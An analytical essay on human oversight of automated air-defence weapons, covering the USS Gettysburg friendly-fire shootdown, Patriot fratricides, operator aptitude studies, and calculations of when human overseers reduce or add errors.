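| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols where there had been a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
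| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain has still not ordered a ceasefire |

Shukla puts the first launch at 11:24 and Air Force Times puts it at 11:25.

The Houthis answered the strike sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. In the hours before the shootdown, the ship's strike group destroyed two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone. Commanders kept some of the returning strike aircraft in the air to help with defense. That decision surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors to voice concern.

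The two fighters were returning to the carrier after refuelling other aircraft. The watch in the Gettysburg's combat information center was changing. At about the same time, a helicopter was landing on the ship, which meant reducing the radar's coverage, and the radar plane overhead had a fault. IFF was failing again, and the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The fighters appeared as unknown tracks, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

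The sailors who had just come on watch did not know that IFF was failing. This was worse than having no IFF, because an aircraft that sent no IFF reply still looked suspicious to them. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a reconstruction written before the Navy released its report, explains that a group under attack fires at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, and that IFF is the last check before firing.

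An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing knowledge matters. Suppose a crew initially thinks a track is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. A missile never answers an IFF query. If the equipment works, perhaps one friendly jet in 100 fails to answer, so silence lowers the odds that the track is friendly to 10 × 0.01 to 1, a chance of about 9%. If the equipment fails one time in three, the odds are 10 × 0.33 to 1, a chance of about 77%.

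But the Gettysburg's crew thought all the friendly aircraft were already on deck. If a crew starts out thinking a track is ten times as likely to be a missile as a friendly jet, it would put the chance that a silent track is friendly at only 3%, even knowing that IFF failed one time in three. So a warning about IFF might not have been enough without someone who knew that fighters were still in the air.

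The first fighter was also flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet, had checked in with the carrier's controllers and was preparing to land. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators as finding "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly. Like the Tornado crew in 2003, these airmen were coming in to land at their own base when its defenders fired at them.

The pilot of the second fighter lit his afterburners. He and his weapon systems officer saw the missile's motor burn out before the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the Gettysburg stopped this missile shortly before impact. If so, somebody aboard caught the second mistake, but only after launch. The ship also tracked a third fighter but did not fire at it.

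The missing ceasefire order did not cause either launch, since the second missile left less than a minute after the first, but it does show how slowly people acted on their doubts. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them.

### Junior operators' errors and commanders' errors

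Junior operators made the first serious mistakes on the Vincennes. Two enlisted petty officers reported the military IFF reply and the descent. The officers above them passed on or accepted those reports without checking the altitude themselves, and the captain authorised the shot. He had little time, but checking the altitude would have taken only a few seconds.

The division is less clear on the Gettysburg, because the Navy redacted the names in its report and press accounts do not give the ranks of the sailors at the consoles. The new watch misidentified the tracks, but nobody had told them about the IFF resets, the information they most needed. Some of the sailors coming off watch must have known about the resets, and not passing that on was a serious failure. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also faulted people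 up and down the chain of command for not raising concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology.

The Associated Press reports that the investigation largely faulted the sailors in the combat information center, while Breaking Defense reports that it blamed the captain most heavily. The published passages of the investigation fit Breaking Defense's account better. Investigators found that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him recover it, but they judged that the decision to shoot was his.

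News outlets also differ on the wording of that judgement. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as do Breaking Defense, The Aviationist and The Washington Times. The War Zone has "neither responsible nor prudent". "Reasonable" is very probably correct, since four of the five outlets use it. The difference matters somewhat, because a decision can be irresponsible even if it looked reasonable at the time. Fogarty had excused the captain of the Vincennes because he found the captain's decision reasonable given what he had heard.

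The captain of the Gettysburg also had bad information. Investigators blamed him for this partly because he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand. A captain who knows that IFF keeps failing can order the crew to report every reset or to confirm silent tracks with the carrier, while a junior operator can only suggest such measures.

Investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose. That would have been hard to do in about 40 seconds. The group operated under the Navy's "command by negation," in which subordinates act unless a superior countermands them. The admiral, much like a Patriot operator in automatic mode, therefore had to intervene to prevent a shot.

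He also depended on the Gettysburg's reports. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a group whose sensors and links all work, and that the known faults called for tighter control from above. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he signed off on the investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group from poor equipment and limited proficiency, according to Air Force Times.

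### The Navy's repairs

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown. An official told reporters, including one from The War Zone, that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems existed across the fleet, not only on cruisers. The Navy worked with its contractors to fix the software. This repair is probably the most valuable, because fewer friendly aircraft will show up as unknown.

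The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which trains warship crews in tactics. The number of initiatives reveals little about whether a new watch would now learn of a failing IFF system. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three causes of the shootdown: too little training together, too little cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Exercises for the whole group could address these causes in a way that software can't, but they need ships, fuel and time, and a shortage of such exercises had caused part of the problem. Breaking Defense reports that the Navy still had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea.

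### Whether the Navy's approach is safer than the Army's

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison of Patriot and Aegis a month before the Gettysburg fired. They argue that the two systems have similar capabilities but the services use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

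The study doesn't rank either approach above the other. It presents the Vincennes shootdown as evidence that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under stress.

The Gettysburg case weakens the contrast between the services. Its crew belonged to the Navy, the service supposedly biased towards the human, yet investigators found that they relied too much on their technology. They also missed a fault that Navy training had anticipated. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly and advises having as many air units as possible look at a silent contact. But it adds that if time is short, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following that advice would treat a silent contact as hostile when a missile might be seconds away, even though the IFF might be faulty.

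Their evidence about the Navy consists mainly of rules, staffing and training documents, which describe what sailors should do but don't measure how often Army and Navy crews actually question a track. The accident record can't show this either, because there are very few accidents and the two services have worked in different conditions. Most Navy engagements in the Red Sea also seem to have gone well. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz in January 2025 that the ships there had carried out far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50 years, and mostly correctly.

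The Navy puts more people between the radar and the missile than a Patriot battery does with its crew of three. How much this helps depends on whether those people have independent information. If five people each independently have a 30% chance of catching an error, there is an 83% chance that at least one will catch it (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five rely on the same faulty track label, that chance may be little better than 30%. On the night of the shootdown, the strike group's first sign that something was seriously wrong came from its lawyer, who had noticed friendly symbols on a track that the Gettysburg had called a missile.

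## Establishing who the operators will be

Engineers settle what a weapon's console will show years before most of its operators join the military. US programmes are therefore supposed to start with a target audience description, which states the aptitude, training and experience of the people who will operate the system. If those people cannot do the job, the programme has to change the equipment, the crew size, how the service selects the crew, or the training. The military calls this process human systems integration, and the Army formerly called it MANPRINT.

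### The procedure and its documents

A target audience description defines who the operators will be before anyone debates how to solve a problem, so a programme can compare the options. Suppose a new operator needs 40 seconds to check a doubtful track but has only 30 in battle. The Army could add a second operator to share the work, select people with higher test scores, or lengthen the course. Engineers could instead show the track's speed and altitude history next to its symbol, so that the operator doesn't have to look for it.

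However, the programme pays for a redesign once, while the training school pays for a longer course every year from a separate budget. A programme manager therefore has a reason to call a design problem a training problem.

The Pentagon's design standard for equipment is MIL-STD-1472, *Human Engineering*, whose H revision dates from 2020. Army Regulation 602-2 governs human systems integration in the Army, and a Pentagon instruction from 2022, DoDI 5000.95, governs it across the services. Hawley lists the seven areas that Army reviewers nominally cover:

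- human factors engineering, the fit between a person and the equipment
- manpower, the number of people
- personnel, meaning what kind of people they are
- training
- system safety
- health hazards
- soldier survivability

MIL-STD-1472 mostly helps make a console's displays and controls easy to use. A console with legible symbols and well-placed switches can still demand a judgement that its operator can't make.

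*Personnel selection influences on remotely piloted aircraft human-system integration* (Carretta and King, 2015) describes two stages in selecting drone crews. The service first looks for candidates with the aptitude to benefit from training, then rules out those who are medically unfit. Neither stage gives candidates experience, so a designer can't assume that a well-selected operator has any.

A programme could use a description of its operators to estimate how well they will perform with a weapon. *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*, an Army study of a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, used field test data to estimate how well soldiers in each aptitude category would do in various scenarios. It treated the soldier as part of the weapon and argued that designers could have made such estimates while they were still developing the missile.

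### What Directive 3000.09 asks of the display

The main American policy on automated weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its interface requirements apply both to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and to semi-autonomous ones. The interface must "be readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".

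These requirements are sensible. In 2003, a Patriot display that met the first one would have warned the tactical director that making a launcher ready could fire a missile.

The directive does not define "trained operators" by course length, level of experience or pass mark, though it is reasonable for it to assume some training. If new soldiers find a display confusing, a programme can therefore either make the display easier to understand or declare that those soldiers are not yet trained. A target audience description removes this ambiguity by stating how much training the operators will actually have.

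The directive also requires the services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The services must review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions. Patriot crews before 2003 would not have met that standard, because they believed the system could not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Whether certification would have revealed this belief depends on what the Army asked crews to demonstrate.

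The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Software that finds targets in video from an unarmed drone may therefore fall outside the interface clauses, even if soldiers fire at the targets it identifies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should itself count as a weapon system when it combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon agreed, the clauses would cover many more junior operators.

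The wording may also be about to change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, according to CSIS, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so a programme should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 clauses.

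### How much aptitude and experience matter

The best measurements of Patriot operators' skill are more than 30 years old. They come from *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers ran soldiers through simulated air battles and compared the results with each soldier's score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which recruits take before they enlist. The military sorts AFQT scores into categories, of which I is the highest. Category IIIA is just above the middle and IIIB just below it.

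A 2005 RAND review by Jennifer Kavanagh, *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*, describes a study of 315 participants, of whom 218 were serving in units and 97 were students on the operator course. They fought battles on a Patriot training simulator, defending a single point, a wider area or both. The table shows the average result that the statistical model predicts for each category.

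| Measure | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield survival, score out of 100 | 68 | 58 | 46 | 37 | 26 |
| Hits on defended assets, out of 28 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Hostile aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | 53 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| Missiles used for 10 tactically correct kills | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

The survival scores make the differences look larger than they are. The review labels them as probabilities of success, but they match what the model would give as percentile ranks. If they are percentile ranks, a score of 46 means that the operator did better than 46% of those tested, not that the operator survived 46% of battles. The more direct measures show a real but limited drop from IIIA to IIIB, with operators shooting down three fewer enemy aircraft and allowing one more hit on something the battery was defending.

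The study's best-known finding is that one step in aptitude category had at least as large an effect as a year of experience. The review's figures allow a rough check. On battlefield survival, each percentile point of aptitude added 0.014 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the operators' results were spread), and each month of experience added 0.015. The review's table labels experience in years, but its formula uses months, and only months fit the finding. The midpoints of categories IIIA and IIIB are about 17 percentile points apart, so one step adds about 0.24 (17 × 0.014), while a year of experience adds 0.18 (12 × 0.015).

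But the model had a separate term for belonging to a unit instead of being a student, which added another 0.40 on survival. A soldier with a year in a unit would therefore beat a student with the same aptitude and no experience by about 0.58, or roughly two category steps. The usual summary of the study makes experience sound less valuable. The 0.40 may not all come from experience, because weaker soldiers may have left before reaching a unit or changed jobs soon after. Unit members had no reliable advantage in protecting assets, though they mostly did better at destroying aircraft and saving missiles.

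Aptitude had a more consistent effect than months of experience. Across the review's 13 combinations of battle and outcome, the effect of aptitude was at least twice its standard error in about 11, while the effect of experience was that large in only three. One possible reason is that months of service are a poor measure of practice at the console.

A bigger problem with applying these results to supervision is that the outcomes in the review measure how well operators fought enemy aircraft. They don't include how many friendly aircraft an operator shot down, or how often an operator noticed that the computer had misclassified a track. An able operator would probably do better on those measures too, but the study doesn't show it.

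The companion study, *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (Winkler, Fernandez and Polich, 1992), is a little more relevant. It tested three-person teams on a communications simulator, with 84 teams from active-duty battalions and 240 straight from the specialist course. The first task was to get a system working in the time allowed. Battalion teams with an average score in the middle of category IIIA had a 63% chance of succeeding, against 47% for those in the middle of IIIB. For new graduates, the chances were 40% and 25%. New graduates needed an average in category II to reach 60%, so time in a unit made about as much difference as one category on this task.

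The second task was to find faults, which is more like supervising a machine that may be wrong. Among the new graduates, a category I team had a 66% chance of finding at least three faults, compared with 29% for category IIIA and 17% for IIIB. The chances of finding a single fault were much higher, at 87% for IIIA and 78% for IIIB. If this carries over to weapons, ordinary crews may cope with one failure but miss the rest when several occur together, as they did on the Gettysburg.

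Training also helped. The RAND review summarises a separate analysis of the fault-finding task by Judith Fernandez, one of the study's authors, that included which of two course syllabuses the soldiers had followed. The better syllabus had a coefficient of 0.926, against 0.042 for each percentile point of aptitude. It therefore had about the same effect as 22 percentile points of aptitude, which is more than the step from IIIB to IIIA. An armed service that can't recruit more able people may be able to get the same benefit by changing how it teaches the people it has.

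Aptitude, training and experience all matter, according to the wider literature, but the studies in the 2005 review mostly examined the military of the 1980s. Kavanagh warned in that review that new technology had made their estimates dated. A general score such as the AFQT may also be the wrong tool for choosing among recruits. The Army Research Institute, the Army's behavioural research organisation, found that aptitude predicted proficiency across Army jobs even after allowing for experience and education, but that scores built for particular kinds of job generally predicted it better than the AFQT did.

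### Novices and experts given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) tested more directly whether experience helps people catch a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

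Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct in about 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the very experienced in 45%. The very experienced were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to resist bad advice, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

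All of these radiologists were doctors, so even the novices had passed much stricter selection than a missile crew, yet aptitude alone evidently did not protect them. The middle group did only slightly better than the novices. If military operators improve in the same way, an extra year at the console might do little to help them catch errors, and the real gain might come only after more years of service than most operators complete.

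The comparison understates the console operator's difficulty in one respect. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and form an opinion without the AI, but a Patriot operator sees only the symbol the computer has chosen and the readings on the display. At Echo Battery in 2003, those readings may have been false as well.

### A description of today's crews

The table below is a sample target audience description for a Patriot console crew and a battalion drone team. The Patriot column draws on the Fort Sill Tribune and the 2019 interviews with Patriot soldiers. The drone column draws on the 82nd Airborne officer's account for the Modern War Institute. I supplied the entries marked as assumptions to illustrate the method, and a real programme would replace them with data from personnel records.

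| | Patriot console crew | Battalion drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | A junior officer and an enlisted assistant, who may be 18 | Soldiers with another main job |
| Aptitude | Assumption: the assistant may be in category IIIB | Assumption: the same |
| Course | Almost 20 weeks for the assistant, with air battles only in the last phase | A short qualification course, or training in the unit |
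| Time with the system | None for new graduates; an average of 2.9 years among operators interviewed in 2019 | Varies; software can change during a single operation |
| Other duties | Radar and power plant maintenance, moving equipment | The main job, plus setting up and moving launch sites |
| Turnover | Assumption: 24 months in the post | Assumption: 12 months in the post |

Designing the display around the average operator is a poor approach, because the display also has to work for new graduates, who may be on shift when a missile comes.

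Turnover can leave a shift without an experienced operator. If soldiers leave the console after 24 months and replacements arrive at a steady rate, half of the operators at any time will have less than a year in the post. If commanders pair officers and assistants at random, both will be in their first year on a quarter of shifts. Commanders could avoid such shifts by pairing each new officer with an experienced assistant and each new assistant with an experienced officer, without changing the equipment or the course.

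Spreading the most capable soldiers across crews may help in a similar way. In the communications study, each additional high-scoring member raised a team's chance of success by about eight percentage points. Moving such a soldier from a strong crew to a weak one would lower the strong crew's chance by about as much as it raised the weak one's. The average would stay the same, but the weakest crew would improve, and it makes sense to worry most about that crew when the weapons can shoot down airliners.

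The Patriot force is likely to become less experienced for a while. Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, reported that the Army plans four new battalions to relieve what it calls its "most stressed force element". To crew them, the Army can take experienced operators from existing units or rely on new graduates, of whom the school at Fort Sill was producing roughly 500 a year in 2019. It will also need instructors, and sergeants who are teaching can't work shifts at the console.

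For drone teams, the 82nd Airborne officer wants a permanent specialty instead of an additional duty. He would choose its members by aptitude tests and observed performance, whereas the Army now relies mainly on volunteers and decisions by individual units. The RAND results somewhat support the tests. A permanent specialty might help more than the tests, because soldiers would stay long enough to learn how the software fails. It would have to include continuing training, because a soldier who has learned the weaknesses of one version may trust the next one for the wrong reasons.

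### How the reviews failed on Patriot

Patriot had human systems integration reviews for about 20 years, but they did not prevent the conditions that led to the 2003 shootdowns. After seeing the Army Research Laboratory's findings, the Army manager responsible for Patriot's requirements asked, "How did we miss all of the things you wrote about?" Hawley went back through the available reviews and test reports to find out.

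The early Patriot reviews concentrated on "1472 issues", such as controls, displays and symbols. Reviewers relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, typically with a panel of recognised experts. This approach was reasonable for the first Patriot, which was only slightly more advanced than the older Hawk missile system. But each upgrade automated more of the work, and the operator's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, while reviewers continued to assess it as if it were manual.

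An expert panel was a particularly bad substitute for junior operators. Experts already know many of the system's quirks, so they may not notice that the display relies on that knowledge. Asking junior operators would not have been enough either because, as Hawley points out, people new to a system often don't realise what they don't know.

The Army had a better method available, which was to measure operators' performance in simulators. In 1978, before the Army fielded Patriot, the Army Research Institute had begun a programme to study how console operators' performance related to selection, training and console design. Its researchers developed measures of performance and built them into a full simulator. The RAND simulations of 1992 also measured what operators did instead of asking for their opinions. Reviewers could have used simulators to find out what junior operators missed, although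 they would first have had to include machine errors in the scenarios.

Hawley found that many of the human failures of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier test results. Reviewers and programme staff most often dismissed them as isolated training issues that the school or the units could fix later, but usually nobody fixed them. The reviews also never mentioned the Three Mile Island nuclear accident or the Vincennes incident, even though specialists had discussed both widely as failures of people supervising complex systems.

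Hawley belonged to the community he was criticising, which makes his admissions more credible. He also stood to gain from concluding that specialists like him should have more influence. His review can show what the documents left out, but not that a better document would have changed the weapon. The contractor, the Army's developers and its testers had overlooked or played down the same problems.

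What happened with Patriot's post-war software suggests that better reviews are not enough. During its trial, Hawley's team made a strong case that the crews lacked the necessary control and training, and the Army's own evaluators reached the same conclusion about the training. A target audience description is meant to expose this kind of mismatch between the job and the crew. This time the reviewers had found the mismatch, but it was still mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

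## Checking whether the supervising task can be done

Once a programme has described its operators, it can calculate whether they can do the job before anyone builds a console. Two calculations will rule out many bad designs. The first compares the time an operator has with the time a check takes. The second compares the number of machine errors an operator will correct with the number of correct outputs the operator will wrongly change. Both need estimates of how ordinary crews perform, and a programme can get rough ones with a stopwatch and a mock-up of the screen.

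### The time budget

The operator's time to catch an error runs from when the console first shows something that could reveal it to the last moment when the engagement can still be stopped. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter from MIT, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan put this at about 15 seconds for a veto in Patriot's automatic mode. They considered this too short to sort out false tracks or to check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

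An invented breakdown of one check shows why:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice that the track looks odd | 4 |
| Open its speed and altitude history | 6 |
| Ask the command post whether a friendly aircraft is due | 20 |
| Decide and press the button | 5 |
| Total | 35 |

A second operator could make the radio call while the first reads the track history, but the check would still take 29 seconds. Leaving out the call would cut the check to 15 seconds, with no margin, and the crew would lose the most useful piece of information. In this example, the programme would have to put the friendly flight plan on the screen or give the crew more time.

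Averages can make a task look easier than it is. If a check takes 12 seconds on average but one in five takes more than 15, the operator will miss a 15-second deadline one time in five. Tracks can also arrive together. If three appear at once, each with a 15-second deadline, an operator who needs 12 seconds per check will finish only one in time. The estimate should therefore be based on slower operators during a busy minute.

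*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes at least five seconds for a human decision, with some exclusions. Five seconds would let an operator stop an engagement they already doubted, but in the example above it is barely enough to notice the track. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* has a better criterion, that a delay must be long enough for a real review without ruling out missions that need an exception. It cites the Tornado shootdown, where by Hawley's count the crew had less than ten seconds.

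### When an overseer helps

Suppose the crew does have time. Its wrongful overrides can still outweigh the errors it catches. Let *e* be the share of its outputs that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *r* the wrongful override rate, as a share of the machine's correct outputs. The machine alone has an error rate of *e*. With an overseer, the errors that remain are the machine errors nobody corrected and the correct outputs somebody reversed:

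total error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

The overseer helps only if this total is smaller than *e*. Taking *e* − *ec* + (1 − *e*)*r* < *e* and cancelling the *e* on each side gives:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*r*, or equivalently *r* < *ec*/(1 − *e*)

A machine that is wrong 2% of the time makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs. An overseer who corrects half of them removes 100 errors. But if the overseer also reverses just over 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 100 new errors and cancels the benefit. If the overseer reverses 3% of them, that adds 294 errors, bringing the total to 394, compared with 200 without an overseer.

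The table gives the highest rate of wrongful overrides at which the overseer breaks even.

| Machine's error rate | Overseer corrects 25% of errors | Overseer corrects 50% | Overseer corrects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

The fewer errors a machine makes, the fewer mistakes its overseers can make before they do more harm than good. A software update that cuts the machine's error rate from 5% to 0.1% could therefore make a useful crew harmful, even if the crew performs exactly as before.

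The condition is equivalent to *c*/*r* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 2% error rate, the overseer must be more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. For an overseer who vetoes at random, *c* equals *r*, so the vetoes help only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. Telling the crew to be more suspicious does not solve this, because it tends to raise *c* and *r* together. A crew improves the ratio only by getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or by getting better information.

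Real overseers can fail this test. In the later cases of the mammography experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time, while the inexperienced radiologists who saw its suggestions would average only about 62%. (The researchers had planted the AI's errors, so the comparison says little about real mammography software.)

The error rate, *e*, is the hardest number to find. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were mistakes, or 18%, but 11 is a tiny sample, and it leaves out the false tracks that crews ignored. The error rate also changes with conditions. For example, a system might be wrong 0.1% of the time on a normal day and 20% of the time when its IFF equipment is failing. If its crew has *c* at 50% and *r* at 3%, the crew does more harm than good on a normal day, because *r* would have to be below 0.05% for the crew to help. When the IFF equipment is failing, *r* only has to be below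 12.5%, so the same crew helps a lot. Such a crew should mostly leave the machine alone until it has a specific reason to doubt it, so somebody has to tell the crew when the IFF equipment fails.

### Errors of unequal cost

So far, every error has counted the same. If an uncorrected machine error causes harm *M* and a wrongful override causes harm *W*, the overseer helps when *ecM* > (1 − *e*)*rW*. The limit on *r* is then the previous limit multiplied by *M*/*W*.

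Suppose the machine's error would be to shoot down a friendly aircraft, and a wrongful override would let a small drone damage a vehicle. If the first is 20 times as harmful as the second, the limit on wrongful overrides in the 2% example rises from about 1% to about 20%, so even a crew that wrongly overrides the machine fairly often is worth having. With the ballistic missile figures used earlier for Patriot, 10 deaths from a mistaken shot and 1,000 from a missile that gets through, the limit falls to about 0.01%, or one wrongful override in 9,800 correct shots. To show with 95% confidence that a crew met this limit, a tester would have to watch it allow roughly 30,000 correct shots without a single wrongful override. Nobody will run that test, so on these numbers the case for letting the machine fire at ballistic missiles by itself is strong, provided that its error rate is about 2%.

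If the system waits for approval and 5% of checks overrun the time available, the crew loses 5% of the correct shots. These count as wrongful overrides in the calculation, even though nobody decided to reject them. In automatic mode, an overrun lowers *c* instead, because the wrong shots go ahead.

### When most alerts are false

Rare targets cause another problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system follows 1,000 tracks in an hour, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others, which sounds accurate.

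| | Tracks | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Not hostile | 990 | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 941 |

The operator gets 59 alerts an hour, and only 16% are real. At 90 seconds each, checking them all takes about 88 minutes. One operator can therefore check 40 in the hour and has to accept or ignore the other 19 without checking them. If the operator picks which alerts to check at random, about three of those 19 will be hostile tracks. A second operator would bring the work down to about 44 minutes each if the alerts arrived at a steady pace, but they won't during a raid.

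Making the system more sensitive hardly changes the operator's load. If it flagged every hostile track, there would be 59.5 alerts. Halving the share of harmless tracks that it flags would cut the alerts to about 34 and the checking time to 51 minutes, and would raise the share of alerts that are real to 28%. Engineers who want to help the operator should therefore usually reduce false alarms first, although this becomes dangerous if the system then misses more hostile tracks.

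The operator also has almost no chance of finding what the machine missed. The 941 tracks that the system didn't flag include an average of 0.5 hostile ones, and checking them all would take 23.5 hours. In a design like this, a person can weed out false alarms but can't safeguard against misses, even if the manual gives them overall responsibility.

### Long watches and rare events

These estimates assume an alert operator, but psychologists' research since the early decades of radar gives reason to doubt that assumption. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the British psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on patrol missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small jumps, one a second, and press a key when it made an occasional double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he found that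 they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter after that.

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), a review of later experiments, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued against the obvious explanation that the task was so dull that people stopped trying. People in those experiments rated such tasks as demanding and were more stressed afterwards. If the review is right, telling a tired operator to concentrate will not help much, but shorter spells at the screen might.

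Mackworth's volunteers had an easier job than a Patriot crew in some ways. They knew exactly what to look for, the signals came about two dozen times an hour, and the watch lasted two hours instead of 12 to 24. But nobody's safety depended on the laboratory task, and a soldier who expects an attack may stay more alert. It is therefore uncertain how much attention would decline at a real console.

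Rarity alone also makes people miss things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff argued in reply, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), that many of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to pressing "no", and that they mostly went away when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used more realistic luggage images in 2009, and many of the misses remained even with a correction button. A way to take back the last decision still takes little to add, and is worth having on a weapon that allows it. Patriot's control for aborting a missile in flight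 gives the crew a few seconds to reverse a decision to fire.

The calculation should use a value of *c* measured late in a long shift in which errors are rare. A ten-minute demonstration in which every third track is wrong will give a much more favorable value.

### Taking over after doing nothing

Noticing the problem is only the operator's first step. Cummings and colleagues point out that after a long idle period, the operator has to reorient just when information is arriving fastest. Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervisory control into loss of situation awareness and decay of the skills for tasks the machine now performs. A long, quiet deployment is likely to cause both.

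Most of the measurements come from cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. A missile operator does not steer, so the figures don't carry over directly. But they suggest that an operator who was thinking about something else may use most of a 15-second window just to understand the screen, and that the time budget should include that time.

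One possible remedy is to keep operators in practice. Cummings and colleagues describe adaptive automation, in which the system changes how much it does according to events, the time or the operator's state. For instance, it might hand back manual control for a set period every hour. Experiments with adaptive automation have found better performance and situation awareness and a lower workload. But designers have to decide in advance what will trigger a change, so an unexpected situation may trigger the wrong one. A Patriot crew would also have to remember what the system is currently doing and could get it wrong, and the tactical director in 2003 already had trouble keeping track of this.

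### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Drones raise the same question in another form, because one person may have to look after several. The usual estimate comes from robotics researchers, among them Olsen and Goodrich in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

number of vehicles = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can work before it needs attention, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long that attention takes. If each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and needs one minute of attention, an operator can serve nine others while the first flies alone, and so can supervise ten in total.

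This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that drones need help one at a time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, *WT*, to the bottom of the fraction, making it *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1. A drone waits while the operator is busy with another one, has not yet noticed that it needs help, or is working out what is going on. In the same example, two minutes of waiting reduces the number of drones one operator can supervise from ten to four.

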